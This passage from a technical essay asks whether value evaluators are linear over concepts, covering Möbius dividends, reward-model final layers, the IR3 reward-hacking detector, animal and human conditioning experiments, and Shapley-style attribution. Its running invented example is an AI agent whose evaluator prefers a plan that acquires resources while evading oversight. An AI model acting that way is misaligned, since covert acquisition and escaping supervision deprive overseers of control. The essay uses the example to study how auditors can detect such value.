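The commenter's worry has a precise mathematical form. A conjunction concept is a single concept that is active only when several others are present together. For a vocabulary of n concepts, let c_T be 1 if a plan contains every concept in the set T, and 0 otherwise. There is one such concept for each nonempty set T, which makes 2^n − 1 in total, if we count the n original concepts as conjunctions of one. Then for every plan S,

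v(S) = v(∅) + Σ over nonempty T of m(T) c_T(S)

where m(T) is the dividend of T.

Since c_T(S) equals 1 exactly when T is a subset of S, the sum on the right includes the dividends of all nonempty subsets of S and no others. The dividend of the empty set is v(∅), so the right-hand side is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S. The previous section proved that this sum equals v(S).

Only these weights reproduce the table. If another list of weights also did, we could choose a smallest set T on which the two lists differ. The lists would agree on every smaller set inside T, so they would give different values for v(T) and could not both match the table.

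In the invented example, the only conjunction with a nonzero weight pairs resources with evading oversight. If we add this pair to the vocabulary as "covert acquisition", the evaluator becomes a plain sum of four terms. The value of each plan stays the same, so the agent still prefers the plan that evades oversight.

Since the result holds for every table, even one filled with random numbers, describing an evaluator as linear in some set of concepts doesn't distinguish it from any other evaluator. The description is informative only if the vocabulary is limited in advance. With twenty concepts, for example, the table has about a million values. A model that allows only single concepts and pairs has 210 weights and a constant, which are too few to fit most tables of that size.

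The brain might have the kind of privileged vocabulary that the commenter asked about. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes argues that the brain groups things into concepts partly by their valence. For example, "contamination" and "flourishing" group things partly by how bad or good they are. Similarly, someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. A brain that forms concepts this way may tend to form ones whose valences add up well. But this makes linearity harder to test, because an analyst who infers a person's concepts from what the person likes has already used the valences that the concepts should predict.

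### Values for new combinations

One way to test linearity is to fix the vocabulary of concepts first, then look at combinations that did not appear in the evaluator's training data. The evaluator cannot have learned a separate weight for these combinations, as it may have for familiar ones.

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) proves a result of this kind for kernel models, which predict the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The theorem applies when the model's representation of its inputs is compositionally structured, which means roughly that the similarity of two inputs depends on which components they share. The output is then a sum of one value for each component and one for each conjunction that occurred in training. For an input with components z₁ and z₂,

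f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂) if the pair occurred in training

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) if it did not

Suppose an evaluator of this kind has learned the right values for resources and for evading oversight, but has only encountered them in separate plans. It will value the pair at 1 − 1 = 0, even if acting on such a plan would return 6. If it later encounters the pair and learns the extra 6 points, it will also add them when it evaluates new plans that contain the pair. It would then correctly value the full plan at 2 + 1 − 1 + 6 = 8 without having encountered all three concepts together.

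If an evaluator gave the pair a 6 without having encountered it before, it would not be adding up components and learned conjunctions in this way. That would be evidence against linearity over the chosen vocabulary, unless the evaluator had learned a concept of covert acquisition elsewhere. This is hard to rule out for language models because their training text covers so much. For people, one also has to rule out innate overrides. Psychologists have long studied the same question in conditioning experiments, where they call the extra unit for a combination a configural cue.

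Another test is to change the value of one concept. Suppose someone comes to dislike an enemy more, and the value of the enemy concept falls from −3 to −5. A linear model predicts that the value of every thought that gives this concept the same weight will fall by the same amount. The thought of fighting the enemy should then become less appealing, but in Byrnes's counterexample it becomes more appealing.

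### Linear final layers in reward models

Trained reward models often are linear in one respect, because their final layer is linear. It takes the activations h₁, h₂, … of the layer before it, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The score is therefore additive in these last-layer features. But the features are nonlinear functions of the whole text, so the score need not be additive in the concepts of a plan.

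We can calculate exactly where an interaction comes from. The interaction of two concepts i and j is a combination of four scores, each of which is a weighted sum of features. The constant b cancels, which leaves

I_r(i, j | S) = Σ over k of w_k I_{h_k}(i, j | S)

where I_{h_k} is the interaction of the same two concepts in their effect on feature k. If the score has an interaction, at least one feature must have one too.

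A network can reproduce the invented example with a single nonlinear unit. As before, a, r and e are 1 if the plan contains the task, resources and evasion respectively, and 0 otherwise. Three features equal a, r and e, and a fourth is max(0, r + e − 1), an operation that neural networks commonly use. The fourth feature is 1 if the plan contains both resources and evasion, and 0 otherwise, so it is a conjunction concept. With final weights of 2, 1, −1 and 6, the network reproduces the value table. The last layer only adds the weighted features, so the interaction of 6 comes entirely from the fourth feature.

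Both brains and deep reinforcement learning models seem to have features that respond to combinations. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024) review evidence about the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions at the front of the brain that are important for decisions. They argue that these regions integrate information about stimulus, context and outcome, and that single units in the late layers of deep reinforcement learning models show similar mixed selectivity. They also argue that linear value signals, the focus of most earlier research, are not enough to describe such representations. Byrnes's claim that the last step is linear could still be true, since downstream neurons could add up the activity of units with mixed selectivity. But the evidence makes it less likely that the terms of that sum are familiar single concepts.

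### The IR3 scorecard

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a linear final layer to break a reward into named parts. They want to detect reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit flaws in its reward model, for example by writing longer answers instead of better ones. Their method does not require access to the original reward model. Using answers from the language model before and after tuning, they train a new network to pick out the tuned model's answer from a set of five. The network's score for each answer is the reconstructed reward.

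The next step is to find readable features in the new network. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activations just before the final layer as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Since the final layer is linear, a sum of features translates directly into a sum of contributions to the reward:

R̂ = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c

Here f_i is how active feature i is on an answer, and ω_i is a fixed coefficient for that feature. The list of terms for an answer is called its scorecard. To find the features responsible for hacking, the method searches for terms that are unusually high on a small set of known hacked answers.

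This works well as a diagnostic tool. In a setting where the reward favoured length, the method found 22 suspicious features in four groups, including redundant restatement and unnecessary caveats. The part of the reward that came from suspicious features separated hacked answers from others with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91 in three settings. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hacked answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Penalising these features in further training reduced the gap between the flawed reward and a more trustworthy one from 1.86 to 0.41 in one setting. But these results would be possible whether a feature represented one concept or a combination of several.

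In the invented example, a scorecard for the full plan might list 2 points for the task, 1 for resources, −1 for evading oversight and 6 for a fourth feature. To name a suspicious feature, Beigi and colleagues collect the 100 passages that activate it most strongly and ask GPT-4o to summarise what they have in common. If the passages for the fourth feature all described hidden bank accounts, its label might be "hidden funds". The scorecard would show an auditor four separate contributions that add up to 8, but not that the fourth requires two of the others.

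A concept's effect can also vary when its coefficient is fixed. Beigi and colleagues describe ω_i as the feature's universal contribution, but it is the contribution per unit of the feature's activity. Adding a phrase to an answer can change the activity of many features at once. The autoencoder can itself introduce interactions, because it keeps only the k most active features and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2, every coefficient is 1, and an answer activates two features with strengths 3 and 2. If a new phrase activates a third feature with strength 4, the feature with strength 2 drops out, and the total rises from 5 to 7 instead of 9.

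Two approximations also separate the scorecard from the reward that shaped the language model. The first is the reconstruction of that reward, which had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original in tests with five known reward models. A reconstruction could rank most answers correctly and still miss an interaction that matters only for rare combinations of concepts. The second is the autoencoder, which adds its own error, although part of its training penalises errors that affect the reward. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) avoids both approximations by training a new reward model on the features of a sparse autoencoder, with a linear final layer. The sum of contributions is then that model's actual score, but the features can still respond to combinations of concepts.

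Beigi and colleagues report no test for interactions between concepts. Their method could allow one if the concepts vary only in the answers. They prove that the data determine the reconstructed reward only up to a constant that may differ between prompts. If four answers to the same prompt cover each combination of two concepts, the constant cancels and the interaction is well defined. If the concepts appear in the prompt, the four scores may contain four different constants, and the interaction could have any value.

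## Experiments on combined value in animals and people

In a conditioning experiment, the experimenter sets the reward for each combination of cues and tests whether an animal or person learns it. The concepts are simple cues, such as a light or an odour, and the value estimate is the learner's prediction of reward. Some of these tasks would be impossible to learn if brains could only add up the values of single cues.

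### The Rescorla–Wagner model

The best-known additive theory of conditioning comes from the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner. In their model every cue has an associative strength V, which starts at zero and changes with experience. The prediction for a compound (several cues presented together) is the sum of the cues' strengths. Byrom (2013), in *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, writes the rule for two cues as

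V_AB = V_A + V_B

After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is 1 if the reward came and 0 if it didn't, ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome. The bracket is the prediction error, and all the cues present share it. Suppose that A and B always appear together, that a reward always follows, and that αβ is 0.2:

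| Trial | Prediction for AB | Error | Strength of A and of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Both strengths approach 0.5, where the pair predicts the whole reward and learning stops. If A already had a strength of 1 from earlier training, the error would be zero from the start and B's strength would stay at zero. Psychologists call this effect blocking and have observed it in experiments.

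The model is also an ancestor of the critics in reinforcement learning. Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022) describe it in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* as a version of the delta rule, an early method for training networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Later researchers extended the rule to predictions over time, which led to reinforcement learning.

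### Positive and negative patterning

Two tasks test whether a learner can do more than add the values of two cues, A and B. In positive patterning, a reward follows the compound AB but neither cue alone. In negative patterning, a reward follows either cue alone but not AB. The interactions in the table assume no reward when both cues are absent.

| Task | Reward after A | Reward after B | Reward after AB | Interaction |
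|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive patterning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative patterning | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A plain sum of two strengths can't match either row exactly. If the three kinds of trial are equally common and the learning rate is small, the strengths settle close to the values with the smallest squared error, which are 1/3 for each cue in both tasks. The model therefore predicts 0.33 for each cue alone and 0.67 for the pair. This order is backwards for negative patterning but correct for positive patterning, where an animal that responds only when its prediction exceeds 0.5 would make no mistakes.

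If an animal responds more to A than to an empty setup, but less to A and B together than to B alone, it is not adding up the strengths of the cues. Assuming that it responds more when its prediction is higher, the first result requires A to have a positive strength and the second requires a negative one, so no choice of strengths or threshold can fit both. This holds even if the background counts as a cue, because the background adds the same amount to every prediction.

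Negative patterning involves a reversal of sign, so rescaling the responses doesn't help either. Positive patterning needs only a sum and a threshold.

The threshold can also be part of the prediction. In Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones's *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022), a prediction can't fall below zero, because an animal can't receive a negative amount of food or shock. If the background has a strength of −1 and cues A and B each have a strength of 1, such a model predicts 0 for either cue alone and 1 for the pair, which is positive patterning.

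### Honeybees

Honeybees can learn both tasks, but negative patterning requires more favourable conditions. In *Bimodal Patterning Discrimination in Harnessed Honey Bees*, Mansur, Rodrigues and Mota (2018) held bees in small tubes and presented a coloured light, an odour or both for seven seconds. On rewarded trials, the bee received a drop of sugar solution. They measured learning by whether the bee extended its proboscis, or tongue, before the sugar arrived. Each bee had ten trials with the light, ten with the odour and ten with both, in mixed order.

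With three minutes between trials, 45 bees learned positive patterning. They responded about equally to the odour and the compound for the first five trials of each kind, and then their responses to the odour alone declined. Another 45 bees failed to learn negative patterning, responding to the unrewarded compound as often as to the rewarded odour. With eight minutes between trials, Mansur and colleagues trained 90 bees on each task, half with a green light and one odour and half with a blue light and another odour. Bees learned both tasks at this interval. The bees that had learned a task could still tell the compound from its parts an hour later.

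The bees that succeeded cannot have simply added the values of light and odour. The failure at three minutes is harder to interpret, because the same species succeeded with a slower schedule. Mansur and colleagues mention earlier studies in which flies and bumblebees learned positive but not negative patterning, which was taken as a sign that these insects cannot learn configurations. But *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations* reports that flies can learn odour tasks that a sum of elements doesn't explain. Failure under one training schedule is therefore weak evidence that an animal can only add the values of separate elements.

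A simulation supports the claim that the two tasks have different requirements. *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* models one of the honeybee's odour pathways as a network of spiking neurons. After training, the network responded more to a rewarded mixture than to its unrewarded components. When the components were rewarded instead, it did not distinguish them from the mixture.

People can also learn negative patterning, though perhaps not always in the same way as bees. Byrom describes work by Shanks and Darby in which people who mastered it were more likely to apply a rule to new cases than to judge them by their similarity to old ones. Someone who has noticed that two foods together have the opposite effect to each one alone can predict the effect of a new pair without having learned a value for it.

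### Configural cues and Pearce's theory

One way to repair the Rescorla–Wagner model is to add configural cues, which are conjunction concepts with their own associative strengths. The model still adds up strengths and uses one shared error. Paskewitz and colleagues compare configural cues to the interaction terms in a regression. With a configural cue, the model can solve negative patterning exactly, and the strengths that do so are the dividends of the value table: 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for the configural cue.

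Pearce's configural theory changes the unit of learning instead. Each pattern of cues that the learner encounters gets a unit, and only the unit for the pattern now present changes its strength. The prediction is a sum over all known patterns, with each pattern's strength multiplied by its similarity to the present one. In the version used by Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025), in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, the similarity of patterns a and b is

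S(a, b) = (n_ab / (√n_a √n_b))^d

where n_ab is the number of cues they share, n_a and n_b are the numbers of cues in each, and d determines how sharply the learner tells patterns apart. If d is 2, A has a similarity of 1/2 to AB and of 0 to B. Negative patterning then requires strengths of 2 for the pattern A, 2 for the pattern B and −2 for the pattern AB. The prediction for A is 2 − 1 = 1, and the prediction for AB is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0.

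Both repairs solve the task, so researchers have to compare them on other predictions. Suppose A and B each predict a reward of 1 on their own, and the learner then sees them together for the first time. A model with configural cues predicts 1 + 1 = 2, because the new configural cue still has a strength of zero. Pearce's theory predicts 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. For cues of unequal value, it predicts the average, much like Byrnes's teddy bear on the bed.

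The models also predict different outcomes for A if the pair then appears repeatedly without a reward until the learner stops expecting one. Psychologists call this extinction. The table assumes equal learning rates and leaves out the background.

| | Rescorla–Wagner | With a configural cue | Pearce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for AB at first encounter | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Prediction for A after extinction of AB | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

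In the plain model, A and B each lose all their strength. Adding a configural cue means A loses less, because the cue takes on a third of the loss. In Pearce's theory, the unit for A doesn't change, and the prediction for A falls only because A resembles AB.

### Human learning experiments

Brudan and colleagues tested the last of these predictions. Students watched an alien creature eat various foods and had two seconds on each trial to predict whether it would become happy, become sad or stay the same. In the first phase, foods A and B each caused a particular reaction on 12 of 16 trials. The analysis covers the 174 of 207 students who learned this phase. The experimenters then changed the screen's background and stopped the reaction. One group saw A alone 16 times, another saw A and B together 16 times, and a third saw A alone 8 times and then the pair 8 times. Finally, everyone saw A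 once more on a new background.

By the end of extinction, almost nobody predicted the reaction. On the final trial, the students who had seen only the pair predicted the reaction again much more often than students in the other two groups. The plain Rescorla–Wagner model, fitted to each student's answers, predicted far less recovery than the students showed. It also predicted a burst of responses when the pair first appeared on the new background, which did not happen.

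Brudan and colleagues then compared how well the models fitted all 179 trials, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Pearce's model fitted best for 107 students, the model with configural cues for 40, and the plain model for 27. Before the penalty, the model with configural cues fitted slightly better than Pearce's overall, but it has six parameters per student instead of five. The evidence against a plain sum is therefore stronger than the evidence for Pearce's model over configural cues. The experiment even included a pair of foods meant to encourage students to add up their expectations. Results from animals are mixed, however. Rescorla found that, in rats, extinction with two trained cues together weakened the response to one of them more than extinction with that cue alone, as a shared error implies.

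The two-second limit may have favoured Pearce's model. Lachnit, Thorwart and colleagues (2013), in *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time*, found that people's responses fit different theories depending on how much time they have. In three of their four experiments, any one or two of three colours led to an outcome, but all three together did not. Elemental models add up the strengths of separate elements, and one of the two in the study also has cues for combinations. Both predict stronger responses to two colours than to one while people are still learning. Pearce's theory predicts the opposite because a pair is more similar to the triple than a single colour is (2/3 compared with 1/3 when d = 2), so the triple's lack of an outcome affects the pair more.

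In one experiment, 36 people predicted illness from colour patterns that stood for bacteria. Working at their own pace, they predicted illness more often for pairs than for single colours. Another 36 people sorted the same patterns against a time limit, and were faster and more accurate with single colours. The difference between the experiments was statistically significant. The other two experiments measured the skin's electrical response before a mild shock. In both, the response in the first four seconds was stronger to single colours than to pairs, while the later response showed no difference. A direct comparison of early and late responses was significant in the experiment with 24 people, which used a simpler task, but not in the one with 16.

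Lachnit and colleagues conclude that people first process a pattern as a whole and analyse its elements later. The early skin response also includes a general reaction to something new on the screen, so it doesn't measure only what people expect. But if their conclusion is right, the same person could assign a combination one value at first glance and another after a few seconds' thought.

### Choosing between complex objects

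Economic decisions raise the same question about options with several attributes. Researchers distinguish elemental evaluation, which adds up the values of separate attributes, from configural evaluation, which assigns a value to their combination. In *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, Pelletier and Fellows (2019) asked whether brain damage can impair one and spare the other. They tested 12 people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe (the lower middle part of the front of the brain), 12 with frontal damage elsewhere, and 24 healthy people. All participants learned the values of artificial objects and then chose between pairs of them.

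The patients with ventromedial damage made worse choices when an object's value depended on the combination of two attributes. Their choices didn't differ significantly from normal when they could add up the values of the attributes. This is causal evidence, which brain scans alone can't provide, that the two kinds of evaluation rely on partly different brain regions. But with a group of only 12, the study could have missed a mild impairment in the additive case.

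In *A Preferential Role for Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Pelletier, Aridan and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 42 healthy people while they bid money for similar objects, and found a matching pattern. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex contributed to the estimate of an object's value when that value depended on the combination of attributes, but not when it was the sum of the attributes' values. The same was true of the perirhinal cortex, a region that helps people recognise objects by their combination of features. But Pelletier and colleagues note that several earlier imaging studies had found summed attribute values in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The region may therefore represent such sums without being necessary for choices based on them.

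Ryan-Lortie, Pelletier and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making*, tracked the eye movements of 39 healthy people in a version of the same task. The objects had one of three upper parts (A, B or C) and one of three lower parts (x, y or z). In the elemental condition, participants learned an average price for each part, such as $28 for B and $21 for y, and were told to add the two. In the configural condition, they learned the average prices of six whole objects:

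| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7 | $42 | – |
| B | – | $14 | $35 |
| C | $28 | – | $21 |

No additive rule can rank these objects correctly, even on a different scale. Replacing x with y makes an object with A more expensive, so y would have to be worth more than x. By the same reasoning, the objects with B require z to be worth more than y, and those with C require x to be worth more than z. These three requirements contradict each other.

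An additive rule can rank at most 12 of the 15 pairs of objects correctly, or 80%. Such a rule gives the three cheapest objects (Ax, By and Cz) the same total value as the three most expensive (Ay, Bz and Cx), because each trio contains every part once. The nine comparisons between a cheap and an expensive object can be split into three sets of three, each using all six objects once. If the rule ranked the expensive object higher in all three comparisons of a set, the expensive trio would have the larger total, so the rule must get at least one comparison in each set wrong. The participants chose the more expensive object on 89% of trials, so as a group they did better than any additive rule could.

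Their behaviour differed between the two conditions:

| Average per trial | Elemental | Configural |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 95% | 89% |
| Time to choose | 3.8 s | 3.2 s |
| Gaze shifts between objects | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Gaze shifts within an object | 3.85 | 3.81 |
| Chose the object they looked at last | 68% | 76% |

Participants compared the two objects part by part more often in the elemental condition than in the configural one. The number of gaze shifts within an object was about the same in both, but configural choices took less time, so the rate of these shifts was about 19% higher in that condition. In both conditions people looked at about 3.5 of the four relevant parts, so the faster choices did not come from ignoring half of each object.

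The configural condition was also harder. Participants needed more training to learn its prices and chose less accurately afterwards. Training in the elemental condition highlighted one part at a time, which may have encouraged people to look at the parts separately. Difficulty could also have contributed to the patients' impairment in the 2019 study, although the comparison with patients with other frontal damage makes a general effect of brain injury less likely.

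### Sums over cues and sums over patterns

A learner that succeeds at negative patterning may still be adding the strengths of configural cues or whole patterns. The experiments therefore rule out only a sum over the features that the experimenter chose, and they do not settle whether Byrnes's claim of linearity is true.

Evidence from brain damage is also inconclusive so far. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) suggests two explanations for the effects of ventromedial damage. The region may be necessary for turning non-linear combinations of attributes into values. Or it may help to build a representation of the whole object, without which patients have to rely on the values of separate attributes. In the second case, the step from representation to value could still be a simple sum. The paper describes patients who gave less weight than other people to a politician's competence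 but about as much to attractiveness. Both explanations fit this result if people infer competence from a combination of simpler features.

Participants in the configural conditions had already learned the price of every object they judged, so they could have remembered six prices without working out how the parts affect one another. A test with new combinations would avoid this problem. Pelletier and colleagues give the example of a chocolate and peanut snack, which may be worth more than its sweet and salty ingredients separately. A bid from someone who has tasted both ingredients but never the combination would show whether they expect that extra value.

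## Dividing a plan's value among single concepts

The full plan in the invented example is worth 8, and an auditor may want to know how much of that value comes from the task (A), from resources (R) and from evading oversight (E). This would be easy to answer for an additive table, but when concepts interact, the answer depends on the rule for dividing the value. Three common rules give E scores of −1, 5 and 2.

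| Rule | A | R | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone contribution | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Removal contribution | 2 | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

### Standalone and removal contributions

A concept's standalone contribution is what it adds to the empty plan, v({i}) − v(∅). Its removal contribution is what the full plan loses without it, v(N) − v(N \ {i}), where N is the set of all concepts in the plan. For example, the full plan is worth 8 and A and R without E are worth 3, so E's removal contribution is 8 − 3 = 5. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) call the removal contribution the counterfactual value in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to rules of this kind.

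Dividends explain why the sums are 2 and 14. A concept's standalone contribution is its own dividend, while its removal contribution is the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain it. The joint dividend of R and E is 6. The standalone contributions leave it out, so they sum to 8 − 6 = 2. The removal contributions include it twice, once for R and once for E, so they sum to 8 + 6 = 14.

The standalone contribution of E is the evaluator's score for evading oversight with nothing to gain, and the removal contribution is how much value this plan would lose if the agent had to stay under supervision. An auditor who is about to block E in this plan needs the removal contribution. However, removal contributions can mislead when concepts are substitutes. The bus and the taxi to the same flight each get a removal contribution of zero, although removing both would lower the plan's value by 4.

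### The Shapley value

Suppose the concepts enter an empty plan one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in value when it enters. The credits depend on the order:

| Order of entry | A | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, R, E | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| A, E, R | 2 | 7 | −1 |
| R, A, E | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| R, E, A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| E, A, R | 2 | 7 | −1 |
| E, R, A | 2 | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A concept's average credit over all orders is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. The credits in each row add up to 8 because they are the changes in the plan's value at each step from 0 to 8, so the averages also add up to 8.

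Many orders give a concept the same context S, so one can also write the Shapley value as a weighted average over contexts. With n concepts in the plan,

φ_i = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

There is a shorter formula in terms of dividends. R and E have a joint dividend of 6, and whichever of them enters second collects all of it. In general, the dividend of a set T arrives when the last member of T enters the plan. Each member is last in the same number of orders, so on average each gets an equal share:

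φ_i = Σ over T containing i of m(T) / |T|

This gives 1 + 6/2 = 4 for R and −1 + 6/2 = 2 for E. E's score combines the negative value of evasion on its own with half of a large positive joint effect, but the score alone doesn't show these two parts. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) describes the same property in machine learning, where Shapley values include interactions between features in the scores of individual features.

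Exact Shapley values require the whole value table. In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that needs at most 42 evaluations for twenty concepts, instead of about a million. It starts from the average of each concept's standalone and removal contributions. In the example, this average is (2 + 2)/2 = 2 for A, (1 + 7)/2 = 4 for R and (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 for E, the same as the Shapley values. The average always equals the Shapley value if no more than two concepts interact at a time, because the standalone contribution leaves out a pair's joint dividend and the removal contribution includes all of it, so the average includes half.

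Interactions among three or more concepts can cause errors. If the averages don't add up to the plan's value, the rule of Hiraki and colleagues divides the difference equally among all concepts with a nonzero standalone or removal contribution. Suppose that a plan gains 1 point if all three members of a committee approve it and 1 point from an unrelated concept. The averages are 1/2 for each member and 1 for the unrelated concept, which add up to half a point more than the plan's value. After the correction, each member has 3/8 and the unrelated concept has 7/8. The Shapley values are 1/3 and 1. Hiraki and colleagues found close agreement with exact Shapley values for neural networks and tree-based models trained on tables of data, but the agreement may not be as close for plans in which many concepts depend on one another.

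### The axioms behind the Shapley value

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two concepts get the same score if they add the same amount to every plan that contains neither.
- Dummy: a concept that never changes the value of a plan gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value table is the sum of two others, each concept's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

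To see why, suppose only one set T in a table has a nonzero dividend, m(T). Concepts outside T never change the value, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry. These scores add up to m(T) by efficiency, so each member gets m(T)/|T|. Any table with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such tables, one for each set of concepts, so additivity determines all its scores.

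An auditor may not need all of these axioms. Efficiency makes sense for dividing money, since business partners can't pay themselves more than they earned, but an auditor has no money to divide among the concepts. Removal contributions that add up to 14 are fine for an auditor who wants to know how much the plan's value would fall if a given concept were removed. They mislead only if someone reads them as shares of the plan's 8 points.

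R and E clearly differ in the example, but the proof applies symmetry to the part of the table that contains only their joint dividend. They are interchangeable there, so each gets exactly 3 of the 6 points.

The dummy axiom rules out some simple ways to make the scores add up. The equal surplus rule, which Hiraki and colleagues discuss, starts from the standalone contributions and divides the remainder equally among all concepts. In the example the remainder is 6, so the scores become 4 for A, 3 for R and 1 for E. The task gets two extra points from an interaction it has no part in. If the analyst added the plan's font to the vocabulary, the font would get a quarter of the remainder, 1.5 points, even though it has no effect on the evaluator.

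Additivity is useful when an evaluator sums the outputs of two networks, because an analyst can score each network separately and add the results. It is also the axiom critics attack most often.

### Objections to additivity and to equal shares

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the sum of two games has no especially clear meaning. It cites a game theory textbook that calls additivity mathematically convenient and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms in its list. Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as dividing the full value equally among all concepts that have any effect, which gives A, R and E 8/3 each.

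Kumar and colleagues don't recommend this rule. They point out that it says almost nothing about an additive model, since a feature with a huge effect gets the same score as one with a tiny effect. Their complaint is that Shapley values can be just as uninformative about a non-additive model. Consider a model that multiplies its d inputs:

f(x) = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_d

Suppose a function f multiplies d independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Replacing any input with its average makes the expected product zero, so only the full set of inputs has a nonzero value, and every input gets a Shapley value of f(x)/d. With inputs of 2, 3 and 100, the output is 600 and each input gets 200, even though 100 is much larger than 2.

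One reply to the first objection is that the Shapley value can be derived without additivity, as the economist H. Peyton Young showed in 1985. He kept efficiency and symmetry and required that a concept's score be at least as high in one table as in another if the concept adds at least as much in every context. A concept's score can therefore depend only on what it adds in each context. Equal division violates Young's condition. In the invented example, A adds 2 points in every context, as it would in a table where nothing else had any effect, but equal division gives it 8/3 in the example and 2 in the other table.

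Young's result doesn't answer the objection about products, but that objection has little to do with additivity. In the value table of the product model, every input is equally indispensable, so efficiency and symmetry alone require equal scores. These scores correctly describe the effect of replacing inputs with their averages, but not the effect of increasing one input slightly. Increasing the smallest input by 1 raises the output from 600 to 900, while increasing the largest by 1 raises it only to 606.

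Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want explanations that average over contexts. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they care about some comparisons more than others. In an example they take from the philosophy of explanation, a beetle grows unusually long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation is necessary by itself. If long wings count as 1, the Shapley values for a beetle with both mutations are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The removal contributions are 1, 0 and 0, which matches the preferred explanation better.

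Kumar and colleagues also cite some evidence from users of SHAP, a widely used set of methods that apply Shapley values to machine learning models. In one study, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, respond to such problems with a different kind of axiom. They note that methods can satisfy the same game-theoretic axioms and still contradict one another, even when the axioms supposedly single out one rule. This can happen because the axioms apply to a given value table, and methods that remove features differently produce different tables. Their own axioms set conditions on how an explanation must behave for a given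 model, and they work out which removal methods and scoring rules meet those conditions.

### Weighted Shapley values and the Banzhaf value

Dropping symmetry allows unequal shares. A weighted Shapley value gives each concept i a positive weight w_i and splits each set's dividend among its members in proportion to their weights. If R has twice the weight of E, it gets 4 of the 6 joint points and E gets 2. The scores are then 1 + 4 = 5 for R and −1 + 2 = 1 for E, while A keeps its 2 points.

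The value table does not determine the weights, so they must come from another source, possibly causal knowledge. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. If acquiring resources led the agent in the example to hide from its supervisors, R would always enter before E, and the scores would be 1 for R and 5 for E. If escaping supervision instead enabled it to acquire resources, the scores would be 7 for R and −1 for E. Whether evading oversight counts for or against the plan would therefore depend on the analyst's causal assumptions, even with the same evaluator and value table.

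The Banzhaf value drops efficiency instead. It is the unweighted average of what a concept adds across all contexts. In the example, E adds −1, −1, 5 and 5 in its four contexts, so its Banzhaf value is 2. A and R also get the same scores as before, because both rules give each member of a pair half of the pair's dividend. For a larger set T, the Banzhaf value gives each member m(T)/2^(|T|−1) instead of m(T)/|T|.

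The two rules differ for the committees from earlier examples:

| Votes needed out of three | Shapley value of each member | Banzhaf value of each member | Sum of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Two | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

When two votes suffice, a member changes the outcome in two of four contexts, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2. The Shapley value puts more weight on very small and very large contexts. With eight concepts, it gives the empty context a weight of 1/8 and a context with three concepts only 1/280. The Banzhaf value gives every context a weight of 1/128. An analyst who expects the other concepts to be present or absent independently, each with probability one half, should use the Banzhaf value, because it is then the expected effect of adding the concept.

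### The core

Another approach is to ask which divisions are acceptable without selecting one. In game theory, a group of players has reason to reject a division if it could earn more on its own. The core is the set of divisions that no group has reason to reject. If v(∅) = 0 and x_i is the score of concept i, a division is in the core when the scores add up to v(N) and, for every group S,

Σ over i in S of x_i ≥ v(S)

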